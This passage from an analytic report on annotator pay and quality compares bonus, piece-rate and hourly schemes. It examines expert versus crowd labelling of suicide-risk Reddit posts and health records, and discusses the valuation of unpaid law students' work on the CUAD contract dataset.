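| 2 | 2 | 90% | 56% | $14.71 |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 9% | $6.00 |

The bonus needed is $5 divided by the difference between the two chances of passing. A bonus contract can therefore work with only two checks, but it is expensive and luck matters a great deal. The researchers recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

Adding more checks has limited benefit, because annotators can adjust their effort to the pass mark. Suppose an annotator needs 90 correct answers out of 100 to pass. With 95% accuracy, they will pass about 99% of the time. With 93% accuracy, they will still pass about 91% of the time, and may decide that putting in less effort is worth the extra risk of failing.

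Pay that rises gradually with measured accuracy avoids this problem because every improvement earns something. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two schemes by how much the employer loses from being unable to observe effort. With *n* checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under gradual pay and to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a single bonus. If these rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by 75% under gradual pay and by 58% under a single bonus. Gradual pay also protects annotators, since one unlucky mistake reduces their pay only slightly.

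Clients often combine a bonus with the threat of dismissal. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), about 10% of the checking tasks were gold questions. Workers earned an extra 50 cents if they got at least 80% of these right, and lost access to future work if they scored below 60%. A worker with a true accuracy of 80% who saw only five gold questions would have had about a 6% chance of losing future work through bad luck.

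### What the gold-question experiment found

Good gold questions must have clear answers and look like ordinary items. To find candidates for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the researchers used an AI model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and chose the pairs where its predictions were most certain. They then asked 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half of the base pay. The pairs included advice on bullying a classmate and smuggling weapons, which might upset the annotators.

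Half of the annotators saw two ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items: both checks right | Accuracy on the other seven items: at least one check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

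The experiment tested how well two kinds of check identify careful annotators. The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for the other kind, but with only 45 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also used far fewer checks than the researchers recommend. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the results cannot show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

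Gold questions are also less suitable for experts because their answers are obvious. A doctor who gets every clear case right has shown attention, but not the ability to judge a difficult one. Where people can reasonably prefer different answers, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether each annotator's own answers are consistent.

### Comparing the three forms of pay

Many researchers combine base pay with a bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed studies of how people make decisions with help from AI, and found that 47 of the 88 papers describing an incentive scheme mentioned both. The combination matters because each form of pay encourages different behaviour.

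Piece rates encourage speed most directly, though a client who pays only for correct work, as Herbst did, also rewards accuracy. They also encourage annotators to favour tasks that pay more for the time they take. The Bangladeshi doctors hired by Ahmed and colleagues earned 400 to 600 taka an hour for writing answers but about 300 for rating them, so any doctor who could choose would have earned more by writing.

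Annotators paid by the hour have no financial reason to rush or avoid difficult items. *Incentive Structures*, Mercor's guide for AI developers, recommends hourly pay at least at the start of a project, partly because instructions change often and each change would require a new piece rate. To discourage idling, the guide suggests monitoring working time or capping paid time per task, though it acknowledges that a cap discourages people from taking complex tasks. Mercor has a financial interest in this advice because it charges a percentage of what annotators earn. It acknowledges that hourly pay can tempt suppliers to recommend overqualified people.

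Bonuses encourage whatever the client measures, which need not be accuracy. *INCLUDE-2.0* rewards labour and variety by adding five cents for each question that contributors must extract by hand and increasing total pay by 10% if the questions cover more than two subject areas. At the base rate of $0.50 per question, someone who supplies 400 questions and qualifies for both bonuses on all of them earns 400 × ($0.50 + $0.05) × 1.10 = $242. Even a bonus for accuracy, such as the £3 offered for labelling building entrances, can be poor value if most annotators would have met the target anyway.

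The forms of pay also divide risk differently. If an item proves unexpectedly difficult, the client pays for the extra time under hourly pay, while annotators on a piece rate work it unpaid. A bonus adds the risk that their work will be checked unfairly. Such risk matters most to people who depend on the income. The typists' choices suggest that many would give up some expected pay for certainty, even when only a few cents are at stake.

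Careful, slow workers do best when the client pays for time and checks accuracy separately. Suppose that one annotator labels 12 items an hour with 95% accuracy and another labels 20 with 85% accuracy:

| Form of pay | Careful annotator's hourly pay | Fast annotator's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| $24 an hour | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| $1.50 for each label | $18.00 | $30.00 |
| $1.70 for each correct label | $19.38 | $28.90 |
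| $20 an hour, plus $6 an hour for at least 90% accuracy | $26.00 | $20.00 |

Paying only for correct labels still favours the fast annotator, who produces 17 correct labels an hour to the careful annotator's 11.4. If both earn $24 an hour, a correct label costs the client $1.41 from the fast annotator and $2.11 from the careful one. The careful annotator becomes better value once each wrong label costs the client more than about $5.60. A missed tumour or a misread contract clause could easily cost that much, but a mislabelled photograph of a cat probably would not.

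However, employers cannot always offer accuracy bonuses. Freelancers who worked on *SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of story summaries, could earn bonuses, but undergraduates could not because their university employment contracts did not allow them. The researchers regularly reviewed the students' work instead. Such reviews take more staff time than automatic scoring, but they let annotators see and dispute criticism. A client who uses hidden gold questions can allow this only by revealing the questions, which then have to be replaced.

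## Suicide-risk posts and clinical records: labels from clinicians, students and crowd workers

Careful annotators are worth more when mistakes are more serious, and few are as serious as overlooking someone close to suicide. In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) had specialists and crowd workers judge the same posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts seek support. The posts are sensitive for both their authors and their readers.

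### The Maryland risk scale

The researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, asked annotators to read up to five posts by one person and choose one of four levels:

| Level | The annotator's judgement |
|---|---|
| None | There is no evidence of risk |
| Low | Some factors could suggest risk, but the person is probably not at much risk |
| Moderate | There could be a genuine risk of an attempt |
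| Severe | There is a high risk of an attempt in the near future |

Annotators had to choose the highest level that any post supported, even if the person later wrote that the danger had passed.

Four experts volunteered to assess 245 people. One coordinated suicide prevention for American veterans, one co-chaired a standards committee for the national suicide-prevention hotline, and one worked in emergency psychiatry at a children's hospital. The fourth was a doctoral student trained in assessing and treating suicidal patients. Two experts received only the four definitions and a request to follow their clinical training. The other two received longer instructions that also listed warning signs under four headings: thoughts (such as feeling like a burden), feelings (hopelessness or agitation), logistics (such as access to lethal means) and context (earlier attempts or isolation).

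The crowd workers came from the platform CrowdFlower, and all received the long instructions. They needed a strong record on the platform and had to agree with the researchers on seven clear test cases. At least three of them assessed each set of posts, and the platform combined their answers into one label. They assessed posts from 865 people, including the 245 whom the experts assessed.

### How often the groups agreed, and which way the crowd erred

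Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.81 among the experts and was 0.55 among the crowd workers. The two experts with long instructions agreed more (0.84) than the two without (0.77), which Shing and colleagues credit to the instructions. With only two experts in each group, the difference could also come from the individuals.

To measure accuracy, the researchers combined the four experts' labels using a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is. They then compared the result with the crowd's labels:

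| Experts' label | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Low | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| Moderate | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 | 115 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 | 44 |

The crowd matched the experts on 123 of the 245 people. Of its 122 errors, 84 were too high and 38 too low. It recognised 34 of the 44 people at severe risk and rated another eight as moderate, but rated two as low or no risk. In total, it rated 96 people as severe, 62 of whom the experts had rated lower.

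Some of these false alarms may not be mistakes. The two experts with long instructions jointly rated 78 people as at severe risk, and the two with short instructions also rated 78 people that way. The two groups of 78 had 61 people in common, but the combined label for all four experts puts only 44 people at severe risk. The two pairs chose the same level for 169 of the 245 people (69%). The crowd might therefore have appeared to raise fewer false alarms if the researchers had compared it only with the experts who had the same instructions. Nobody could check the experts' ratings against outcomes, because Shing and colleagues had no health records and did not know what happened to the people who wrote the posts.

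Non-experts sometimes underestimate distress. Shing and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which two novices tended to see no distress in tweets that an expert had labelled as mildly distressed.

### Why a missed case and a false alarm have different costs

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, describe the harms of missed cases and false alarms. Missing a high-risk case can waste the short period in which a prompt assessment and restricted access to lethal means save lives. A false alarm can lead to an unjustified involuntary evaluation or a call to the person's emergency contacts. It can also take away a place where people felt safe to talk, which makes them less likely to seek help later. Too many false alarms wear out the staff who review them.

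A project can allow for this imbalance when it combines labels. Suppose that a missed severe case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that *p* is the chance that a person is at severe risk. Flagging the person does less harm on average when:

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/21, about 4.8%

Suppose three annotators assess each person in a forum where 18% of people are at severe risk, as in the Maryland sample. Each annotator recognises 80% of severe cases, wrongly flags 10% of everybody else, and makes mistakes independently of the other two. Somebody flagged by only one annotator still has an 8% chance of being at severe risk. A majority vote would dismiss that person, although a review would be worthwhile.

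The answer changes when severe risk is rare. If one person in 1,000 is at severe risk, someone flagged by two of the three annotators has only a 1.4% chance of actually being at that level of risk, and a flag is justified only when all three agree. A rule that works for a crisis forum could therefore overwhelm the staff of an ordinary social network with false alarms.

Bonuses also have to reflect that some mistakes are more harmful than others. If every wrong label costs an annotator the same amount, the annotator has no extra financial reason to avoid the more harmful mistake. But if only missed cases reduce the bonus, annotators can protect it by flagging everybody.

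### What the Maryland labels cost

Shing and colleagues do not say what they paid the crowd workers. In *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, Dooley (2022) calculated from the dataset's records that a crowd worker's assessment of one person cost nine cents on average. After talking to experts, Dooley estimated that an expert's assessment would cost $5.35, almost 60 times as much. That figure is hypothetical because the dataset's experts were unpaid.

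The posts averaged roughly 250 words a person. If reading and judging them took one minute, nine cents works out to $5.40 an hour, not counting preparation time. The researchers wanted crowd workers to label 1,097 people, but participation tailed off after 934. They suspect that with few tasks left, newcomers saw little point in studying the long instructions and taking the test. At one minute a task, somebody who spent ten unpaid minutes preparing for the last 20 tasks would have earned $1.80 in half an hour, or $3.60 an hour.

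### Pay in newer health datasets

Researchers building health datasets have since reported a very wide range of pay. Cecil and Freedman, who studied chatbot answers, paid medical professionals and students in medical training an hourly rate that rose with experience and always exceeded $18. The workers could choose their hours, up to ten a week. To review doubtful passages, Cecil and Freedman hired general practitioners through Prolific at $130 an hour and fact-checkers at $30. The two groups reached the same verdict on 73% of the passages, but both usually found an error, so they would often have agreed by chance.

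In *TN-Eval*, Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked with licensed therapists to measure the quality of the notes that therapists write after a session. The researchers spent $206 on each note a therapist wrote and $190 on evaluating each note. Therapists wrote 50 notes and evaluated those and 100 more by AI models, so the total cost was at least $38,800. The therapists may have received less than the researchers spent.

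Annotators still in training can cost far less. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) paid three doctoral students in clinical medicine 100 yuan ($14) each for about an hour's work. *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can detect invented medical facts, paid three Americans with biomedical training $50 an hour. *Move by Move* (2026) hired five licensed psychologists to label therapy sessions, but describes their pay only as "fair market hourly rates".

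In this table, a dash marks missing information.

| Annotators | Pay | Training or guidance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Shing and colleagues | None | Long instructions for two of the four | Alpha 0.81 |
| Crowd workers, Shing and colleagues | About 9 cents a person | Long instructions and seven test cases | Alpha 0.55 |
| Psychiatrists who checked labels, Krishnan and colleagues | None | Written definitions, no practice | Weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |
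| Medical professionals and students, Cecil and Freedman | Over $18 an hour, by experience | Written guidelines | Alpha 0.15, including AI researchers |
| General practitioners, Cecil and Freedman | $130 an hour | Written instructions | 81%, alpha 0.05 |
| Fact-checkers, Cecil and Freedman | $30 an hour | Platform's skills test, written instructions | 67% |
| Licensed therapists, Shah and colleagues | $190 for each note evaluated | Detailed checklist | Alpha 0.49 to 0.62 |
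| Clinical doctoral students, *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* | $14 for about an hour | Briefing | — |
| Biomedical annotators, *MedFabric* | $50 an hour | Briefing by call | — |

The groups cannot be ranked by their agreement figures, because each had a different task. The general practitioners' alpha is close to zero partly because they found an error in nearly every passage they saw.

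Location can affect pay even more than qualifications do. The doctors who worked for Ahmed and colleagues in Bangladesh earned less than $4 an hour, while an American general practitioner on Prolific earned over 30 times as much.

Some projects pay by the item. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026), a project on therapy conversations, paid annotators 31.9 cents a sample, which comes to $9.57 an hour at the stated two minutes per sample.

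### How privacy limits who can do the work

The Maryland researchers could use an open crowd because the posts were already public and Reddit users are anonymous. In the United States, research on such material is usually exempt from full ethics review, but an ethics board must confirm the exemption. As a precaution, the team replaced usernames with numbers.

Shing and colleagues were much stricter about who could use the finished dataset than about which crowd workers could label it. The crowd workers needed only a good record and the right answers to seven test cases. Other researchers must apply to the American Association of Suicidology for access, and a panel checks that they have followed ethics procedures, will protect the data and will not link it to other sites.

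More recent projects set conditions that most crowd workers could not meet. Krishnan and colleagues do not distribute the text of the posts in their dataset, because a search for the exact words could lead to whoever wrote them. They offer the posts' identification numbers and labels to named researchers at a recognised institution who sign a data-use agreement, which limits what they may do with the data. Anyone who wants the Chinese group chats in *SuiChat-CN* (2026) must provide identification, a research plan and proof of employment, which a freelance annotator might not have.

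*Adapting from Downturns* (2026) studied more than 1.5 million conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service. The service had already removed identifying details, but the conversations are still too private for the researchers to share, so anyone who labels them has to work with the service or with a team it has approved.

Hospital records restrict the choice of annotators further. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist trained four oncologists, who then answered questions about 100 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, at a German hospital. Two oncologists assessed each patient, so each oncologist assessed 50. They read the files in the hospital's records system, which they already used at work. Two of them also labelled the records of 20 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of American hospital records with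 the names removed. Researchers must complete a training course and sign an agreement before they can access it.

A smaller pool of eligible annotators should push pay up, especially if the annotators also have to spend time getting access. Suppose the training course and paperwork take four hours and the labelling takes ten. If the client pays $30 an hour for the labelling alone, the annotator earns $21.43 per hour worked. The client would have to pay $42 per hour of labelling to raise that to $30.

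Restricted access can also lead to unpaid work, because the people allowed to see the data are often the researchers' colleagues. The two psychiatrists who checked labels for Krishnan and colleagues worked in the same hospital department as the psychiatrist who had recruited them, and received no compensation. *TheraAgent* (2026) recruited physicians by word of mouth through the researchers' professional networks. A junior doctor may find it hard to refuse such a request from a senior one, even when participation is voluntary.

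A client can recruit experts much more widely when the material contains nothing private. Cecil and Freedman found their general practitioners on Prolific, where Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had recruited hundreds of specialists in 32 fields, including medicine, for *EXPERTQA*. Both projects concerned AI-generated answers rather than patients' records. De-identifying records can therefore save money on recruitment, but it may also remove details an annotator needs to choose the right label, such as a date or a family relationship.

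### Dividing the work between students and clinicians

Few projects can afford to have two clinicians label every post. For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had four mental health professionals label Reddit posts about crises such as suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and child abuse. In each of the first three rounds, two of them labelled the same 60 posts, and the team used their disagreements to improve the guidelines. After that, one professional labelled each post and a senior psychologist settled ambiguous cases.

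A project can use cheaper annotators for the first stage. For *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of memes about suicide, one annotator from psychology and one from computing labelled each of 900 memes, and a third person decided when they disagreed. Their kappa on the severity of the suicidal content was 0.65. For *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), four undergraduates attended four workshops over two weeks before labelling how engaged people were in a therapy exercise and how much they revealed. Students can plausibly learn to make these judgements, unlike diagnoses, in two weeks.

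The Maryland results give a rough idea of what such a division would save. Suppose three crowd workers assess each of the 245 people at nine cents each, and one expert then sees only the people whom the crowd has flagged. At Dooley's estimate of $5.35 for an expert's assessment, the costs would be:

| People an expert sees | Total cost | Severe cases no expert sees |
|---|---|---|
| All 245, with no crowd stage | $1,311 | 0 of 44 |
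| The 172 rated moderate or severe by the crowd | $986 | 2 of 44 |
| The 96 rated severe by the crowd | $580 | 10 of 44 |

Sending experts only the people rated severe saves the most money but misses almost a quarter of the severe cases, while the middle option misses two. In Dooley's simulations, a single expert chosen at random recognised about 91% of severe cases, so one expert would miss about four of the 44 even without a crowd stage. The $325 saved by the middle option would pay for another expert's opinion on 60 people, which might recover more cases than the crowd stage lost. Dooley proposes a similar three-stage system, in which a language model, then non-experts, then experts each see a smaller group of people, but would not use an open crowd in a real system. Social-work trainees could replace the crowd.

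Shah and colleagues found that the most time-consuming part of evaluating a therapy note was checking each sentence against the session transcript. They used licensed therapists throughout, but acknowledge that non-experts could do this checking. A trainee could check the sentences, leaving the therapist to judge whether the note omits anything important.

AI models now do some of the routine labeling. Byun and colleagues had their professionals label only the 1,020 posts used to develop and test AI systems. For about 4,200 training posts, they accepted any label that at least two of three AI models agreed on. The models' majority vote matched the professionals' labels exactly on 84.5% of the test posts. That figure may be slightly too high, because a psychologist had reconsidered 131 test labels on which two of the models differed from the professionals. Reviewing only those labels could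 raise the models' scores but not lower them.

Whoever does the first stage, clinicians should also review a random sample of the undisputed items to catch mistakes that the first annotators share.

### Do experts give better labels?

The Maryland study is weaker evidence for experts than it appears, because the researchers measured everyone's accuracy against the experts' own labels. An expert who made the same mistake as the other three would have counted as right. To know whether expertise is worth paying for, a client needs to separate the effect of what experts know from the effects of how they work and whom they work with.

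In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical knowledge did not make annotators better at spotting errors. Judged by the general practitioners' later verdicts, medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. This ranking is uncertain because the groups labelled different passages, which were not randomly assigned. Cecil and Freedman suggest a likely reason for the gap is that students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. If that explains the gap, requiring every annotator to look things up would improve the labels more than hiring people with better qualifications.

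Label quality also depends on care, even among qualified professionals. The therapists who worked for Shah and colleagues evaluated notes in two ways, and their quick overall impressions misled them. When they rated how faithful each note was to the session on a five-point scale, they gave the AI models' notes higher average scores (4.68 and 4.90) than notes written by therapists (4.43). When they checked every sentence against the transcript, they found 87% of the content in the therapists' notes faithful, compared with 69% and 72% for the AI models. Checking each sentence also raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.62.

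Training can bring less qualified annotators close to experts. For *Towards Suicide Prevention from Bipolar Disorder with Temporal Symptom-Aware Multitask Learning* (2023), two psychiatrists checked labels made by the project's own annotators, and alpha for suicide risk was 0.88. *RSD-15K* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.72 on suicide risk among three trained annotators and attributes it to detailed rules, similar backgrounds and an unhurried schedule. But four computer science undergraduates and a faculty member reached only 0.56 for *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), about the same as the Maryland crowd, although they used criteria that psychology experts had validated.

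The benefits of training may not last. For *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three postgraduates with a background in psychology practised on 50 conversations until their kappa reached 0.75. Their kappa averaged 0.61 in the two-week evaluation that followed. Their judgements may have diverged over time, or they may have become familiar with the practice conversations.

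Experts may also agree because they have learned the same habits. The three psychiatrists in the study by Krishnan and colleagues came from one department, and any two of them disagreed on only two or three of 20 posts. They never differed by more than one level, which explains the very high kappa. The researchers used a weighted kappa that squares the distance between two labels, so a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that 20 posts are few and that the labels on the other 496 depend on one psychiatrist.

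Some apparent expertise is just knowledge of a labeling convention that anybody could follow. When a post expresses both a current wish to die and a current plan to attempt suicide, the guidelines used by Byun and colleagues require only the label for the plan. An annotator who ticks both has understood the post but still gets the label wrong. Adding a sentence to the instructions would prevent this error at a much lower cost than hiring annotators with clinical degrees.

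Doctors also disagree on questions of value, despite their clinical training. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether possible decisions in 50 cases promoted a given value, violated it or did neither. On average, two physicians agreed 59% of the time. A client that hires a single doctor for such work gets one person's opinion, regardless of the pay.

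Shing and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues in which combined crowd judgements were as good as experts' on many language tasks. In the Maryland study, however, the crowd's combined labels matched the experts' only half the time, perhaps because the workers shared the same misunderstandings. Adding more workers would not correct shared misunderstandings, and the same is true of the students' majority votes.

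None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pay. The Maryland experts were unpaid and agreed with each other far more than the crowd workers did, but Shing and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers had less training and less commitment to suicide prevention. A proper test would randomly offer clinicians either $60 or $130 an hour to label the same records with the same instructions, offer students two lower rates in the same way, and have a separate panel judge the labels without knowing who made them.

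## Legal contracts labelled by law students: expert prices and student labour

Trainees can also do the first stage of legal annotation and leave the checking to professionals. Law students labelled 510 commercial contracts for CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, and experienced lawyers reviewed their work. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) estimated in *CUAD* that the dataset was worth over $2 million at lawyers' fees of $500 an hour. The students were apparently unpaid volunteers for the Atticus Project, a Californian non-profit.

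### Clauses and contracts

The annotators highlighted every passage that belonged to one of 41 categories. Some categories cover basic facts, such as the date of the contract or the state whose law governs it. Others cover terms that restrict a company, such as a promise not to compete with the other party, or expose it to costs, such as unlimited liability for breaking the contract.

Labelled clauses make up about 10% of an average contract, and a single category makes up about 0.25%. An annotator who highlighted nothing in a category would still label about 99.75% of the text correctly, so the main risk is overlooking a clause.

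All the contracts came from EDGAR, a public database where companies must file certain contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most commercial contracts are confidential, as Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) note in *ACORD*, a later dataset that the Atticus Project helped to build. Disclosing them could harm the companies that signed them. The EDGAR contracts are neither confidential nor harmful to disclose, so volunteers could read them and the project could publish them. Companies had already replaced some confidential details with asterisks or blanks, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CUAD*.

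Filed contracts also contain more of the rare clauses. EDGAR may have hundreds of contracts with an exclusivity clause, while one company may have only one or two. But filed contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, so an AI system trained on them may do worse on ordinary ones. COHUBICOL's academic review, *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)*, adds that some types of contract are scarce. For example, only three of the dataset's 510 contracts are non-compete agreements.

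### Training and review

Each student trained for 70 to 100 hours, with video lessons and live workshops from experienced lawyers, quizzes and practice contracts. The labelling rules filled more than 100 pages. The work then went through five stages:

1. Students read the contracts and highlighted the clauses.
2. They searched for keywords to find clauses they had missed.
3. They compiled a report on each category and marked any clauses that looked wrong.
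4. Lawyers reviewed the reports and answered questions, and the students made corrections.
5. An AI contract-review tool listed passages that nobody had labelled but that seemed to belong to a category. Students and lawyers added the correct ones and repeated the search until nearly all the remaining suggestions were wrong.

The keyword and AI searches matter because a lawyer who reviews only the highlighted clauses cannot see what the students overlooked.

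Researchers still disagree about the quality of the labels. *ContractEval* (2025) used CUAD to test language models and cited the students' training as a guarantee of accuracy, though hours of training do not measure accuracy. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests for AI, left CUAD out after inspecting it, partly because it was unclear whether a short or a long highlight should count as correct.

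MAUD, a dataset of merger agreements from the same non-profit, offers better evidence of how accurate such students are. Its students had the same 70 to 100 hours of training and worked in teams of three that had to agree on each answer. The reviewing lawyers' impression was that they agreed with about 80% of the students' annotations, but the team had not kept the records needed to calculate agreement (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023). After the review, an outside lawyer answered 440 questions from one of the hardest categories and disagreed with only three labels, then accepted the original answers after discussing them with the team. Review by lawyers therefore seems to have corrected many errors that three trained students had shared.

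### Pricing the work at a lawyer's rate

Hendrycks and colleagues based their estimate on 9,283 pages, at least four reviews of each page, five to ten minutes for each review and a rate of $500 an hour:

9,283 pages × 4 reviews = 37,132 page reviews

37,132 × 5 minutes = 3,094 hours, worth $1.55 million

37,132 × 10 minutes = 6,189 hours, worth $3.09 million

They call "over $2 million" a conservative estimate, but reaching that total requires about six and a half minutes a page. Their lower figure of five minutes gives much less. The later reviewers also worked partly from reports of extracted clauses, which should take less time than reading whole contracts. Experts can also misjudge how long work takes. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, specialists including corporate lawyers estimated that a sample of tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours each,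 but other specialists completed them in an average of 1.37 hours.

The hourly rate makes a much bigger difference. ACORD's student annotators earned $20 to $35 an hour, while Wang and colleagues valued non-lawyers' time at $150. The table applies these rates to CUAD's estimated hours.

| Hourly rate | Value at 5 minutes a page | Value at 10 minutes a page |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (lawyer's fee, used for CUAD) | $1,547,000 | $3,094,000 |
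| $150 (value of a non-lawyer's time, used for ACORD) | $464,000 | $928,000 |
| $35 (highest student wage for ACORD) | $108,000 | $217,000 |
| $20 (lowest student wage for ACORD) | $62,000 | $124,000 |

The same hours are worth 14 to 25 times as much at a lawyer's rate as at a student's wage. That gap doesn't measure how much the students were underpaid, because the $500 an hour is what a client pays a law firm, and it covers offices, insurance and the partners' profits as well as the lawyer's salary. Lawyers also worked some of the hours. If they did one of the four reviews and students earning $27.50 an hour did the other three, the work would be worth about $676,000 at 7.5 minutes a page, and the lawyers' quarter of the hours would account for 86% of that. The Atticus Project gives the dataset away, so it didn't keep $2 million that it could have shared.

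The calculation is more useful for estimating what it would have cost to pay the students. The 22 students credited on the project's website would have spent 1,540 to 2,200 hours in training, which the $2 million estimate leaves out. Paying them $20 to $35 an hour for the training and all four reviews would have cost roughly $93,000 to $294,000, a large sum for a small charity but not for a well-funded AI laboratory.

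A common defence of not paying students is that they are beginners whose main reward is learning. This is also hard to reconcile with valuing their work at lawyers' rates, because beginners' hours would not be worth $500 each, and training would be a small return for hours that were. The same problem affects MAUD, which Wang and colleagues valued at over $5 million by applying the $500 rate to all of the more than 10,000 hours worked by students, lawyers and machine-learning researchers.

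### Were the students paid?

CUAD's students were probably unpaid, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they received any money. The best evidence is the introduction to The Atticus Project's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) (Commercial Contracts) Labeling Handbook* (2021), which calls the people who labelled CUAD "our volunteer annotators". The project also tells donors on its *Support Us* page that volunteers create everything it produces. That is not true of ACORD, whose students were paid, but Wang and colleagues state that none of MAUD's 36 annotators received money.

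The law students did receive public credit. The Atticus Project's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD)* page lists 16 lawyers, eight "law student leaders" and 14 "law student contributors". The copy of the list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, leaves out one of the students. None of the students is among the paper's four authors, and neither the paper nor the handbook's introduction mentions academic credit.

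Following standard guidance on documenting datasets would have made clear how the law students who labelled CUAD were compensated, if at all. The template in mlr3fairness, a software package for checking whether AI models are fair, includes questions about whether students, crowd workers or contractors collected the data and how they were compensated. The equivalent entry for CUAD on Hugging Face refers readers to the description of the labelling process, which doesn't mention pay. Dataset creators who follow such a template have to disclose unpaid work, but they can still use it.

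### Is it fair to use unpaid students?

The main argument for unpaid student annotation is that students get training and experience in return. CUAD's students spent up to 100 hours learning a skill that law firms expect of junior lawyers, and they kept learning from the lawyers' corrections afterwards. But students probably learn less as the work becomes routine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe contract review as repetitive and "especially boring", and a student is unlikely to learn much from the hundredth governing-law clause that they didn't learn from the first ten. The argument is therefore stronger for leaving students unpaid while they train than while they label.

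Employers may also treat wages and training as substitutes. ACORD's paid students received only five to ten hours of training, though their task was different and they could reuse many of CUAD's labels. A student who wants to practise contract law might reasonably prefer the longer training to the wages, but one with rent to pay might need the wages.

Academic credit is a more formal kind of compensation, but students usually pay tuition for it, so a student who earns credit by labelling contracts may in effect be paying to work. Defenders can reply that the student would have paid for those credits anyway and that the university must provide teaching in return. That defence depends on the teaching, so a placement with regular feedback and varied tasks is easier to justify than a semester spent highlighting dates.

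Consent is a separate problem, because a professor who asks students to label data may also grade them or write their references. Some students will agree because they are afraid to refuse, even if the professor would not hold a refusal against them. This was probably less of a problem for CUAD, whose supervisors were practising lawyers working through an outside organisation, although these lawyers could still be useful contacts for a student seeking a job. MAUD's volunteers had joined the organisation to build the dataset, which also suggests they took part willingly.

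Paying students does not remove their supervisor's power over them, because they still depend on the supervisor for references. But a student who felt unable to refuse is at least paid something for the work. A professor can reduce the pressure by recruiting outside their own classes, or by having a colleague recruit and keep the names of those who decline confidential.

Unpaid work also excludes students who need wages. If CUAD's 22 students did three of the four reviews at 7.5 minutes a page, each spent about 158 hours labelling, on top of roughly 85 hours of training. A student who gave up paid work at $20 an hour for all those hours would have lost $4,860. The contacts and experience then go mainly to students who can afford to work unpaid, which may widen the gap between them and their classmates.

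A small non-profit can reply that without volunteers there would be no dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that CUAD would lead to cheaper legal help for individuals and small businesses, who often sign contracts without reading them. This defence is reasonable for a project with no money, but weak for a laboratory that pays for expensive computing and not for annotation. Companies can also use CUAD for free, so the students' unpaid work partly benefits businesses that could have paid for it.

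ACORD paid its students, while 12 lawyers worked for free. This is a fairer compromise because practising lawyers usually have another income and do not depend on the project for a grade. Other legal non-profits also ask qualified people to volunteer. Gao (2025) invited volunteers to label how court decisions treat earlier ones for the Free Law Project, which is building a free tool to warn readers about cases that later courts have overruled or criticised.

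### What practising lawyers add

For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 practising lawyers judged the quality of legal work written by AI. Forty came through Snorkel AI, a data company, and 11 from two large American law firms, who worked for free. The researchers valued the Snorkel lawyers' time at $125 an hour and the law-firm lawyers' at $1,000, for a total of $48,500. At $125 an hour, CUAD's estimated hours would be worth $387,000 to $774,000. Much of its $2 million valuation therefore comes from using law-firm fees instead of the price of hiring a lawyer to annotate.

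The higher price bought harder judgements, not faster work. CUAD's students looked for clauses that matched written definitions. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* assessed whole pieces of legal work, scoring them against a list of criteria or comparing them with one another. Almost 60% of the lawyers were senior associates, counsel or partners. At the guideline of 20 minutes, each evaluation would cost about $42 at the lower rate and $333 at the higher one. No students did the same evaluations, so the project did not measure how much the lawyers' experience improved the results.

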